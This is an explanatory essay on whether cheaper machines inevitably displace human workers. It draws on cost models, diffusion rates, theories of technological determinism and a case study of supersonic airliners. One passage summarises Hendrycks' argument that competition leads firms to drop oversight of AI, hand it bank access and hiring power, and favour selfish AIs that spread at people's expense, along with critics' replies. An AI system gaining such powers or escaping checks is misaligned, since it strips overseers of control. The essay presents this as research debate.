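# Do cheaper machines always replace people? Testing the claim against history

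## The claim that cheaper machines always replace people

Many forecasts about AI and robots assume that once a machine can do a job for less money than a person, employers will give the job to the machine. The strongest version of this idea, the cost-driven inevitability claim, is that a cheaper autonomous option always replaces the human one unless a government bans it.

An autonomous option is a machine or program that does a whole task without a person operating it, as opposed to a tool that helps a person do it. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay for the authors' automation company Mechanize, explains the difference with room cleaning. A person using a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a humanoid robot can clean it alone, and a thousand such robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. Displacement means that the machine takes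 over most of the work people did in a given use. A hotel whose robots clean one room in ten has not displaced its human cleaners, because they still do most of the cleaning.

If cheaper machines always replace people, anyone who can forecast costs can forecast jobs, and a society that wants to keep people in some line of work can do so only with a ban. If the claim fails in some kinds of cases, forecasters need to know which kinds, and the history of technology is the obvious place to look.

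### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that cheaper machines always replace people can mean quite different things, and evidence that refutes one version may not refute another.

The boldest version of the claim is that cheaper machines will always replace people, and soon. *15 Insights into Humanoid Robotics*, from RethinkX, a research group that studies technological disruption, forecasts that humanoid robots will disrupt human labour in every sector within 15 to 20 years. It bases this forecast on a historical rule that disruption has always followed when a technology cut costs at least tenfold against the existing system. The group's main example is the horse. Seba, Dorr and Libby, in *This time, we are the horses*, report that horses provided 95 percent of private vehicle-miles on American roads in 1907 and less than 20 percent in 1922.

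The "always in the end" version of the claim allows more time. Barnett and colleagues expect machines that fully substitute for people to replace them in the long run, and they think barriers only delay this. Their view goes further than the claim as stated above, because they count even a ban as a delay, but they don't say when replacement will happen.

The most guarded version of the claim is that cheaper machines replace people "only where the advantage is quick and overwhelming". Barnett and colleagues also use this version when they discuss human cloning, which people seem able to develop but have not. They argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring benefits, and that resistance fails against technologies with fast and very large benefits.

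A dishwasher shows what it would take to refute each version of the claim. It is legal, familiar and roughly autonomous, since it does the washing alone but somebody has to load and empty it. It also saves a little money. Entergy's *Dishwashers*, an advice page from an American electricity company, reports that it uses 37 percent less water than washing by hand and takes more than $40 a year off the energy bill. Even so, many owners leave it idle. According to EIA's *Appliances in U.S. homes* (2026), a table from the US government's energy statistics agency, 99.47 million American homes had a dishwasher in 2024, and 19.17 million of them, about 19 percent, used it zero times a week. The share was much the same in the 2020 survey, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *20% of U.S. households with a dishwasher don’t even use it*.

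Suppose the dishwasher really is cheaper for two-person households once everything is counted, but after twenty years most of them still wash up by hand. That would refute "always and soon" but not "always in the end", because a defender could ask for another twenty years. To refute that version, the households that wash by hand would have to keep doing so, with no drift toward the machine, for so long that asking for more time was no longer reasonable. (If a defender never names a date, no historical record can test the claim.) Neither finding would refute the guarded version, because a difference of $40 a year is not overwhelming. Refuting it would take something like a whole class of busy restaurants that wash every plate by hand, at many times their rivals' cost, for years without losing business.

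The same survey weakly supports the guarded version. Of 112.99 million homes with a clothes washer, only 1.50 million, a little over 1 percent, do no loads in a week. Washing clothes by hand is much harder than washing plates, so the machine's advantage is larger, and nearly everyone who has one uses it. The comparison is loose, since some people probably have a dishwasher only because it came with the kitchen.

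### Invention, use and displacement

Arguments about inevitability often mix three questions: whether somebody invents a technology, whether people use it, and whether it displaces those who did the work before. These events can happen centuries apart. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) mentions Hero of Alexandria's ancient steam engine, which existed long before anyone built a steam-driven mill.

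The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four stages in the development and spread of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a decision to use such a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads. They argue that these stages run at different speeds and expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applies the scheme to lawyers. Creating the next large language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

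Even when every firm adopts a machine, it may not displace workers. A firm can give the research tool to every lawyer and employ as many lawyers as before. RethinkX, though sure of the final outcome, expects robots to spend perhaps a decade mostly doing work for which employers cannot find people, and only later to take jobs that people hold. RethinkX also insists that robots perform tasks and do not have jobs. Most jobs include many tasks, so a machine may take over several of them without eliminating the job.

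We should therefore check which of the three questions a piece of evidence bears on. Much of the historical material in Barnett and colleagues' essay concerns invention. For example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Coincidences like this suggest that if one inventor had not made the discovery, another would have. They provide little evidence about how fast factories adopted the process or what happened to anyone's job.

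The best-known cases on the other side are chemical weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and supersonic airliners, the usual examples of technological restraint. Restraint here means a decision not to develop or use a technology that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue, though how strong the incentive was is open to question in each case. None of these cases involved a machine that would have replaced a worker. Poison gas competed with other weapons, nuclear aircraft engines competed with engines that burn ordinary fuel, and supersonic airliners competed with slower ones that also had pilots. These cases can show how a technology stalls between invention and widespread use, and whether cost, poor results or a prohibition stalled it, but they cannot show directly whether employers will keep paying people when a cheaper machine is available. Testing that requires cases in which machines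 competed with people for the work, such as the automatic telephone exchange, which connected calls that human operators used to connect.

### What counts as cheaper, and for how long

The hourly price of a machine is a poor guide to whether it is cheaper than a person. The figure that matters is full cost: running cost plus supervision, correction of errors, liability, and the cost of switching. The switching cost is the one-time cost of reorganising work, equipment and staff around a new technology, and an employer has to spread it over the hours the machine will work. Per hour of work, then,

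full cost = r + s + e + l + K/H

where r is the running cost, s supervision, e the correction of errors, l liability, K the switching cost and H the number of hours over which the employer spreads it.

Suppose a hotel cleaner costs $20 an hour and a robot costs $10, about the price at which RethinkX expects humanoid robots to enter the market. The remaining figures are invented. The robot works at the cleaner's pace. One supervisor on $30 an hour watches six robots, which adds $5 an hour to the cost of each. Breakages and repeat cleaning add $2, insurance adds $1, and a refit costing $20,000 per robot, spread over 10,000 hours, adds another $2. The total is $20 an hour, so the hotel saves nothing by buying the robot. If the supervisor can watch thirty robots, supervision falls to $1 and the robot is $4 cheaper than the cleaner. RethinkX expects the robot's own price to fall below $1 an hour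 before 2035. With six robots to a supervisor, that would bring the total to about $11, nearly all of it for things other than the robot. A falling machine price therefore matters a great deal, but past a certain point the full cost depends mostly on how much supervision and repair the machine needs.

Full cost also makes the idle dishwashers weaker evidence than they seem. One owner in the FOX 10 Phoenix report said that washing by hand is easy and quick with two people in the house. A dishwasher may save that household water and still not be cheaper once the bother of loading and emptying it is counted.

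The diffusion lag is the time from when a technology becomes cheaper at full cost to when it takes over most of a use. Published figures for the speed of technological change rarely measure exactly this. Seba and colleagues count 15 years for the horse's decline, but they start in 1907 without claiming that the car became cheaper at full cost that year. Brooks, a roboticist who writes about technology forecasts, says the technologies that reshaped the economy, such as domestic electrification and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale. The two figures are compatible because the first describes private road travel in one country and the second describes the remaking of an economy. The choice of starting date also makes a large difference. If a machine sat unused for forty years because it cost more than a worker, those years are not evidence against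 the claim.

A strict counterexample to the claim is a case in which the option was cheaper at full cost, legal and available for long enough, and still did not displace the alternative. Each condition rules out an easy reply in the claim's defense. How long is "long enough" depends on the version being tested. RethinkX's own horizon of 15 to 20 years is a reasonable standard for "always and soon", but "always in the end" provides no standard.

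Most historical cases will be less clear-cut than that. Forecasters also use them as a reference class, a set of past cases from which they estimate how likely a new case is to go the same way. The estimate depends heavily on which cases they choose. In RethinkX's *Doesn't framing the disruption as inevitable shut down debate* (2026), the precedents for robot labour are electricity, the automobile and the smartphone, all of which spread very widely. Adding supersonic airliners would change the estimate, but whether they belong in the set needs to be argued.

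### Technological determinism

The claim reflects an older and broader idea called technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed course and shapes society more than society shapes it. The opposite view, social construction, is that society shapes technology and decides what its effects will be. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, write that the academic study of science and technology has conclusively rejected determinism. Determinism is still common in public discussion. The main example in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) is a lecture by Senator Bernie Sanders, who describes AI as a force that arrives from outside and acts on people, even though he wants higher taxes on the wealthy and a shorter working week. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize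 essay, rejects what he calls total determinism and argues that people can influence which technologies come first.

The claim that cheaper machines always replace people has few defenders among those who have thought about it. Weaker versions are more useful here because they specify when machines replace people.

Heilbroner made the classic argument that the technology of production follows a roughly fixed sequence, with the steam-mill after the hand-mill and nuclear power after electricity. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, technology seldom leaps ahead, and its general direction is fairly predictable. He gave two reasons for the sequence: a society must first know how to build a technology, and it must have the industry to make the parts. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for instance, had trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder. Heilbroner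 acknowledged that none of this was proof.

Heilbroner was much less of a determinist about whether people adopt a machine. Labour-saving machinery, he wrote, will not be readily accepted where labour is abundant and cheap. Manufacture with interchangeable parts began in France and then, independently, in England, but did not become established in either country. It succeeded in America, which had high wages, no guild traditions and a government that supported it. Heilbroner borrowed the philosopher William James's phrase "soft determinism" to describe the influence of machines on social relations. He thought technology looks most like an outside force in market economies, because the market largely governs both the search for improvements and their adoption, and nobody in particular seems to have chosen the result.

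Allan Dafoe, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject and now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives competition the central role. An old saying against determinism holds that technology merely opens a door, and in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe replies that military and economic competition pushes people through it. A group can ignore a new technology until another group uses it to gain an advantage. The first group must then adopt it too or lose resources to the second.

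His main example is Japan. He says its rulers brought the gunmakers together and paid them to stop making guns, so the country lost the technology for roughly 200 years. The choice lasted until 1853, when Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon, and Japan began to modernise. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that Japan could hold out so long because it is an island. The case supports Dafoe's mechanism and shows how long a society can refuse a useful technology when its rivals are far away. Dafoe thinks much of the disagreement among scholars comes from scale, because some study single decisions, where they find human choice, while others study centuries and find something closer to a fixed course.

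Both accounts replace "always" with conditions. Heilbroner argues that a labour-saving machine needs expensive labour and a market, and Dafoe argues that a technology needs a rival who has already put it to use. Analysing the claim that lower costs make replacement inevitable in the same way gives six conditions for a machine to displace people.

1. The machine has a real cost advantage, so that at full cost it does the same work for less than the person.
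2. Whoever decides whether to use the machine gains from the saving.
3. The organisation is able to rearrange its work, equipment and staff around the machine.
4. Rivals put pressure on those who hold back, so that keeping people on costs an employer business or a country its security.
5. The machine's results in everyday use are acceptable to the people who have to work with it, pay for it or live with its mistakes.
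6. No law or other binding rule forbids the machine or reserves the work for a person.

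## The argument from cost to displacement, step by step

The argument from lower cost to displacement has four steps. First, somebody will build a machine that can do the job. Second, buyers will prefer a machine that does the whole job to one that helps a person do it. Third, each employer will switch once the machine costs less than a worker. Fourth, competition will put employers who keep their workers out of business. Someone could accept some of these steps and reject others, so each needs its own evidence.

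### Somebody will build the machine

Barnett and colleagues spend most of their essay on this step. They picture technology as a tree in which every invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope, for example, until someone had learned to grind lenses. Once the earlier inventions exist, they argue, the next one follows quickly, whoever makes it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany, working separately, ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Their AI example is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train such a model had existed only since about 2020.

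Barnett and colleagues also cite societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs, like Europeans, irrigated their fields, laid out cities on a grid, used money and kept a standing army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that societies facing the same problem tend to find it.

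Drago replies with the example of the wheel. People in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never built carts, although the Maya had paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the llamas' backs. Like Hero's steam engine, the wheel shows that people do not always put an invention to use. But it is not a strict counterexample, because Drago does not estimate whether a cart would have moved goods more cheaply than a porter.

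The same invention can also be worth far more in one place than in another. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of different characters, while European printers needed a few dozen letters. Switching therefore cost much more in China, and movable type transformed publishing in Europe first.

Some critics of the Mechanize essay put more weight on accident. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, and a different officer might have helped start a nuclear war. Accidents like this can change history, but they probably matter less for the spread of a cheap machine, such as a hotel cleaning robot, because thousands of employers decide separately whether to use it.

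Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held some technologies back. They allow for this with three exemptions:

- A society can easily restrict a technology when something else works about as well for nearly the same money. They put nuclear power in this group, because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity can also heat homes.
- A society may leave a technology alone when its benefits would take many decades to arrive, as with human cloning.
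- A ban may delay a technology without stopping it. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

The exemption for good substitutes also applies to jobs, because when a machine does a person's work, the available substitute for the machine is the person. If the machine saves only 10 percent, people can do the work about as well for nearly the same money, and by the essay's own reasoning a society could easily do without the machine. The argument therefore covers only machines that are much cheaper or much better than people. Barnett and colleagues believe that AI will have that kind of advantage in almost every job. Drago notes that their claim starts with technology in general and narrows to technologies that offer a decisive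 advantage, and he objects that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including fracking, geoengineering and much medical research. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. A defender of the inevitability claim can answer that many of these cases involve a prohibition, which the claim allows for.

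Grace's example of penicillin is harder to answer because nobody had forbidden it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930, bacterial disease killed about 300,000 Americans. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. The eleven years of neglect count against the idea that valuable technologies always arrive soon, but not against the idea that they arrive eventually.

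Writers disagree about how much a delay matters. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technological determinist, replies that plenty of the world's water sits in lakes and glaciers, some of it frozen for over a million years. The paper also argues that how a change happens matters as well as where it ends. The United States, Canada and India all left British rule, but Canada did so gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A forecast with no date leaves out the length of the delay, which matters to workers because forty years is a whole career.

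### From helping to replacing

An employer with a capable machine could still keep a person in charge and use the machine as a tool. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this arrangement is unstable. Gwern calls a system that only advises a person a "tool AI" and an autonomous system an "agent AI".

Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about bottlenecks. If a person accounts for a fraction f of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/f times as fast. His example is a trading firm in which a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes. Better software can never make the firm trade more than twice as fast while the overseer remains. As the software improves, the firm gains more by removing the overseer.

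He also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. In the late 1990s grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007 the human partner was a weakness, and human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. This is unusually easy to discover in chess because every game ends in a clear result. A hospital or a bank may not know for years whether its human checkers prevent more mistakes than they cause.

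Gwern also argues that an agent can do everything a tool can do and more, because it can always choose to only give advice. These extra options do not make an agent cheaper to use. A program that can make payments can also make wrong ones, and its owner has to pay for the mistakes or for someone to prevent them. The bottleneck argument is strongest where speed is valuable, as in a trading firm that loses money over delays of microseconds. An accountant's client rarely minds waiting a day for a signature. Gwern accepts that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, although he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

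Drago thinks that tools could keep up. More people want to buy tools that help them work than there are companies that want to automate whole jobs, he argues, so the makers of tools could learn faster and cut their costs faster. His precedent is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on price. That history is consistent with the view that the cheaper option wins, but it also shows that people can influence which option becomes cheaper. (Both sides have a commercial interest here: Drago's company, Workshop Labs, builds AI for individual users, and Mechanize works on automation.)

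The price of accuracy is a better reason to expect people to stay involved. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for. Each further gain in accuracy takes more data and computing than the last, so going from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good. The firm stops when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it would save, and people do the remaining work. In the model, this division of work can be the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just during a transition to full automation.

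Li and colleagues applied the model to computer vision, using 420 tasks from 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 experts. For firms acting separately, the work worth automating accounted for about 11 percent of the pay for those tasks, and most of the savings came from partial automation.

That figure offers workers only limited reassurance, because the share worth automating rises sharply when many firms split the development cost of one AI service. A general-purpose model with millions of customers is closer to that situation than to a single firm training its own system. Li and colleagues also find that firms that adopt a system usually automate the large majority of the task, so partial automation can still displace workers.

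*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) reaches an all-or-nothing result because it treats the cost of a task as a simple weighted sum, so doubling the AI's share of the work doubles the AI's part of the cost. The cheapest choice is then to give the whole task to whichever worker, human or AI, has the lower risk-adjusted cost, even if the difference is only one cent. If instead the last few percent of a task cost the AI far more than the rest, as Li and colleagues argue, the cheapest choice is often to divide the task.

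### When an employer switches

RethinkX states the cost argument most plainly, arguing that adoption follows once a form of labour arrives that is "many times cheaper and more capable" than the alternative. This describes a machine that is both better and much cheaper, and few people would expect an employer to turn one down for long. Adoption is harder to predict when a machine costs less to run but makes more mistakes or needs expensive changes to the workplace.

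The full-cost formula handles these cases. Counting tasks instead of hours, and including liability in the losses from errors, an employer who wants to minimise costs should adopt the machine when

h > r + s + pL + K/N

where h is the cost of having a person do one task, p the chance of an error, L the average loss from an error and N the number of tasks over which the employer spreads the switching cost K. Running cost is still r, and s now covers supervision and any other human work that remains.

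Suppose, using invented figures, that a person does a task for $10 and a machine does it for $1. A person still has to handle 30 percent of the tasks, which adds an average of $3 per task. The machine makes an error in 1 percent of tasks, and each error costs $300, which adds another $3 per task. Switching to the machine costs $2 million.

| Cost per task | Over 500,000 tasks | Over 1,000,000 tasks |
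|---|---|---|
| Running the machine | $1 | $1 |
| Human work that remains | $3 | $3 |
| Expected loss from errors | $3 | $3 |
| Switching cost | $4 | $2 |
| Full cost of the machine | $11 | $9 |
| Cost of a person | $10 | $10 |

The machine is cheaper than the person only above about 667,000 tasks, even though its running cost is a tenth of the person's. An employer with 500,000 tasks should therefore keep the person, while one with a million would save money by using the machine. This means a large company might automate while a small competitor that could buy the same machine sensibly does not.

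As with the hotel robot, making the machine cheaper has a limited effect. Even if the machine were free, its full cost over 500,000 tasks would be exactly $10 a task, and the employer would gain nothing by switching. Halving the error rate would save $1.50 a task, more than the employer would save if the machine cost nothing to run.

The comparison also has to include the cost of people's mistakes, as it does for the machine. The example assumes that the $10 already includes this cost. If it doesn't, and people make the same $300 mistake as often as the machine does, the true human cost is $13 and the machine is cheaper at both volumes. An employer who counts only the machine's mistakes will keep people on for too long.

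Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, use nearly the same rule in a model of the whole economy. A producer gives a task to AI when computing, review and correction together cost no more than human work. Esposito and Zhang measure review and correction in hours of human labour. If these take 30 percent of the time a person would need to do the task, the producer uses AI as long as computing costs no more than 70 percent of the price of human work. Higher wages make AI more attractive, but they also make review and correction more expensive.

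They add that the discounted value of a firm's future savings must cover any fixed investment. This can reverse the result in the table, so that a well-run company declines to buy a machine that looks cheaper before discounting. Suppose the million tasks arrive evenly over five years. Before the switching cost, the machine saves $3 a task, or $600,000 a year and $3 million in total. But an employer who requires a return of 20 percent a year values those savings at only about $1.8 million today, less than the $2 million it costs to switch. At 15 percent they are worth just over $2 million, and the investment barely breaks even.

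The inequality also assumes that whoever makes the decision pays all the costs and keeps all the savings. If customers bear $2 of the $3 expected loss from errors, the machine costs the employer $9 a task over 500,000 tasks, and the employer adopts it even though its full cost is still $11. Conversely, a manager whose budget shrinks by whatever the machine saves has little reason to buy it.

### What competition adds

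An employer may keep people on out of habit, loyalty or caution even when a machine is clearly cheaper. The last step in the argument, from Dafoe, is that rivals will take business from such employers. RethinkX points out that many companies in many countries are developing robots at once, so no single firm or nation can block their development.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how the pressure might work inside a company. At first people check the AI's work carefully. After months or years in which the AI needs no correction, the company drops the checks to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer instructions, such as asking for a new marketing campaign instead of specifying each advertisement, and later gives it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist these changes lose out to competitors that accept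 them.

In the worked example, this process would gradually reduce the cost of the remaining human work. Over 500,000 tasks, the machine would become cheaper if that cost fell from $3 to anything under $2, provided that errors did not rise. That condition matters because a year without a visible mistake is little evidence about a mistake that happens once in ten years.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, sees this as a case of natural selection. Selection requires variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast the variants spread. He argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, and he worries most that selection will favour selfish AIs, which spread at people's expense.

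Critics have mostly attacked that conclusion. In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asks for a formal model and notes that people will spread the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility and obedience. They argue that even ruthless competition between companies is not blind selection, because engineers and buyers can look ahead. But they agree with Hendrycks that AIs competing and reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger.

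These are good replies to the fear of selfish machines, but they offer little comfort to someone worried about losing a job. An obedient machine needs less supervision and causes fewer expensive surprises, so if buyers select for obedience, machines will probably displace workers sooner.

Hendrycks concedes that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that drives selection. Some critics of the Mechanize essay similarly argue that humanity may become better at coordinating and could then choose which technologies to develop. Sceptics answer that this could take centuries, while AI may transform work within decades. Grace thinks people exaggerate the difficulty, because coordination does not always require a world government or even a treaty. People already avoid many things simply because others would disapprove.

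A simple model shows how quickly competition might work. Let x be the machine's share of the work in some industry, and suppose that firms using the machine grow faster than firms using people by a constant yearly rate b. Then

dx/dt = b × x × (1 − x)

The share grows slowly when few firms have the machine, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when few firms are left to convert. This is logistic growth, and it produces an S-shaped curve. The ratio of machine work to human work, x/(1 − x), grows exponentially at rate b. When the machine's share goes from 10 to 90 percent, the ratio goes from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, so the time required is

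ln(81)/b ≈ 4.39/b years

The change takes about 22 years if b is 0.2 and a little over 4 years if b is 1.0. These values of b are illustrations, not estimates. The earlier rise from 1 percent to 10 percent takes about 12 years if b is 0.2, and for much of that time the machine could easily look like a failure.

In *Time for a Change*, Grubler (1997) measured the same 10-to-90-percent interval for 265 technological, economic and social changes in the United States. The average was 41 years, a rate of about 0.11. Intervals of 15 to 30 years were the most common. Cars replaced horses in only 12 years, a rate of about 0.37. Grubler suggests this was quick because horses and cars both have working lives of about ten to twelve years, so owners soon had to buy a replacement anyway. These figures cover changes that succeeded, and Grubler notes that a realistic history of innovation would consist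 mostly of ideas that never got started. His averages can therefore suggest how long displacement takes, but not how often it happens.

The logistic model as written above has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the machine eventually does all the work, which is what a forecaster needs to show. Grubler's version includes an upper limit. If 60 percent of customers insist on dealing with a person, the machine's share still follows an S-shaped curve but levels off at 40 percent, and there is no displacement. In the early years, this curve can look almost identical to one that reaches 100 percent.

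The growth rate also depends on how strong the competition is. A restaurant that pays too much for washing up may lose business to a cheaper one, but a household that washes its own plates has no competitors. At a rate of 0.02, which is still positive, the change from 10 to 90 percent takes about 220 years. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as if it were arbitrarily strong. A positive rate with no upper limit below 100 percent is enough for cheaper machines to always replace people eventually, but the rate must also be high for this to always happen soon.

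If disruption means that robots go from doing 1 percent of the work to 90 percent within RethinkX's horizon of 15 to 20 years, the adoption rate would have to be between about 0.34 and 0.45. Robots would have to spread through every sector of the economy roughly as fast as cars replaced horses.

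## Supersonic airliners and nuclear-powered aircraft: was there a cost advantage?

Today's airliners fly at about the speed of Boeing's first jets, and no air force has a nuclear-powered aeroplane, although in the 1950s many engineers expected airliners to keep getting faster and the US Air Force hoped to fly bombers on nuclear reactors. Both cases are standard examples of technological restraint. But if the faster airliner and the nuclear bomber cost more than the alternatives, these cases are not evidence against the claim that the cheaper option inevitably wins.

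Hopes for supersonic airliners were reasonable at the time. Jets had just begun to replace propeller airliners, and fighters already flew faster than sound. In 1959, a British government committee recommended building a supersonic airliner and foresaw sales of 150 to 500. It accepted that supersonic flights would at first cost more than flights on ordinary jets, but expected better technology to narrow the gap.

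### Why supersonic flight costs more

As an aircraft pushes air aside, it creates pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound, about 660 miles an hour at cruising height. When the aircraft flies faster than that, the waves cannot move ahead of it and pile up into shock waves. The engines have to supply the energy that the shock waves carry off, in addition to the energy any aircraft needs to overcome drag.

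Designers can limit the extra drag with a needle-shaped body and narrow, swept-back wings, but such wings give poor lift at the low speeds of takeoff and landing. Engines involve a similar compromise, because a supersonic airliner has to fly both below and above the speed of sound on every trip. A turbofan, which pushes a lot of air fairly slowly, works best below the speed of sound, while a turbojet, which pushes less air much faster, works better above it.

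The Anglo-French Concorde cruised at about twice the speed of sound, which takes roughly five to seven times as much fuel as subsonic flight. Passengers and cargo made up only about 6 percent of its weight, compared with 20 percent for a Boeing 747. With 2 percent less range, Concorde could not have crossed the Atlantic.

The shock waves also cause the boom. Waves from different parts of the aircraft merge on the way down into two sudden jumps in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail, according to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposed rule from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. People on the ground hear a crack like thunder. The aircraft makes this noise for as long as it flies above the speed of sound, so people hear the boom all along the route.

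Military aircraft made 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City during six months of 1964 so that the FAA could measure public reaction, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). About 27 percent of residents said they could not accept repeated booms.

### What a seat on Concorde cost

The table compares early-1970s estimates of the cost of flying one seat for one nautical mile between London and New York. The last column multiplies each estimate by the length of the route, about 3,000 nautical miles.

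| Aircraft | Cents per seat-nautical-mile | Cost per seat, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 | 2.40 | $72 |
| Boeing 707 | 3.04 | $91 |
| Concorde | 4.50 | $135 |

The Concorde figure was a forecast, because no airline carried passengers on Concorde until 1976. If the forecast was right, a seat on Concorde cost nearly twice as much as a seat on a 747. The 747, also a new aircraft, cost about 21 percent less per seat than the 707.

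Concorde's cost disadvantage was smaller than its fuel disadvantage because fuel was cheap and because a faster aircraft can in principle make more crossings in a day, which spreads its price and its crew's wages over more miles. Fuel stopped being cheap with the oil crisis of 1973. Suppose fuel accounted for 0.4 cents of the 747's 2.4 cents, and Concorde used five times as much, or 2 cents' worth. Tripling the price of fuel would then raise the 747's cost to 3.2 cents and Concorde's to 8.5 cents, more than two and a half times as much per seat.

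The second reason no longer held once Concorde was in service. British Airways had expected to fly each aircraft for 7.5 hours a day but averaged only 2.6. Concorde cost about twice as much to buy as a 747 and carried about a quarter as many people, so each seat cost about eight times as much.

Cost per seat doesn't account for the time passengers saved. Concorde halved the journey, saving about three and a half hours. On the early estimates the extra cost was $63, or $18 (about $135 in 2024 money) for each hour saved. A banker or a film star might value an hour at more than that, which arguably made Concorde the cheaper option for them. Most passengers would rather have kept the money, and Concorde would have had to attract them too in order to displace subsonic airliners.

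Airlines once held options on more than 100 Concordes, but nearly all the airlines dropped out. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France, which paid far less for them than they cost to build. Even leaving out the cost of the aircraft, both airlines lost money on Concorde in nearly all of the first five years. Only the route between London and New York made a profit.

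Britain might have stopped much earlier, but its 1962 agreement with France had the force of a treaty and contained no exit clause, so leaving could have meant paying France hundreds of millions in compensation. France wanted the project for prestige and to develop its industry, whether or not it made money. The two governments knowingly built the more expensive machine, which is the opposite of an employer refusing a cheaper one.

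British Airways later ran Concorde at an operating profit by dropping unprofitable routes, raising fares and cutting overheads. That profit excluded the cost of developing and buying the aircraft. After a crash in 2000 and the fall in air travel that followed the September 2001 attacks, Air France stopped flying Concorde. British Airways would then have had to pay nearly twice as much for maintenance and parts, and it retired its Concordes in 2003.

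### The end of the Boeing 2707

President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, the day after Pan Am reserved six Concordes. The government wanted it to be larger and faster than Concorde. Boeing won the competition at the end of 1966 with the 2707, whose wings would swing outward for landing and back for supersonic flight.

The design got heavier as the engineers worked on it. A heavier aircraft needs larger engines or wings, which add more weight and require more fuel. Boeing gave up the swinging wings in 1968, but by about 1969 it still expected the aircraft to weigh 100,000 pounds more than a 747, carry two-thirds as many passengers, and cost twice as much to buy.

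Boeing paid for the 747's development with its own money, but it objected to contributing even a quarter of the cost of its supersonic airliner, the 2707. This is better evidence than a published forecast, because Boeing knew the design well and had good reason to back a profitable aircraft. Late in 1969 the Department of Transportation demanded that the engines be 12 decibels quieter. Boeing replied that it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production and that the government would have to pay for any further changes.

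Congress ended the funding in 1971, after the government had spent more than $800 million. The FAA did not ban civil supersonic flight over land until 1973, so the ban cannot have caused the cancellation directly, although the prospect of a ban might have.

### Did the ban stop supersonic airliners?

Some American officials blame regulation for the absence of supersonic airliners. In the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, says "outdated rules held back our engineers and manufacturers". In its proposed rule, the FAA calls a complete ban an unnecessary restraint on the growth of American aviation.

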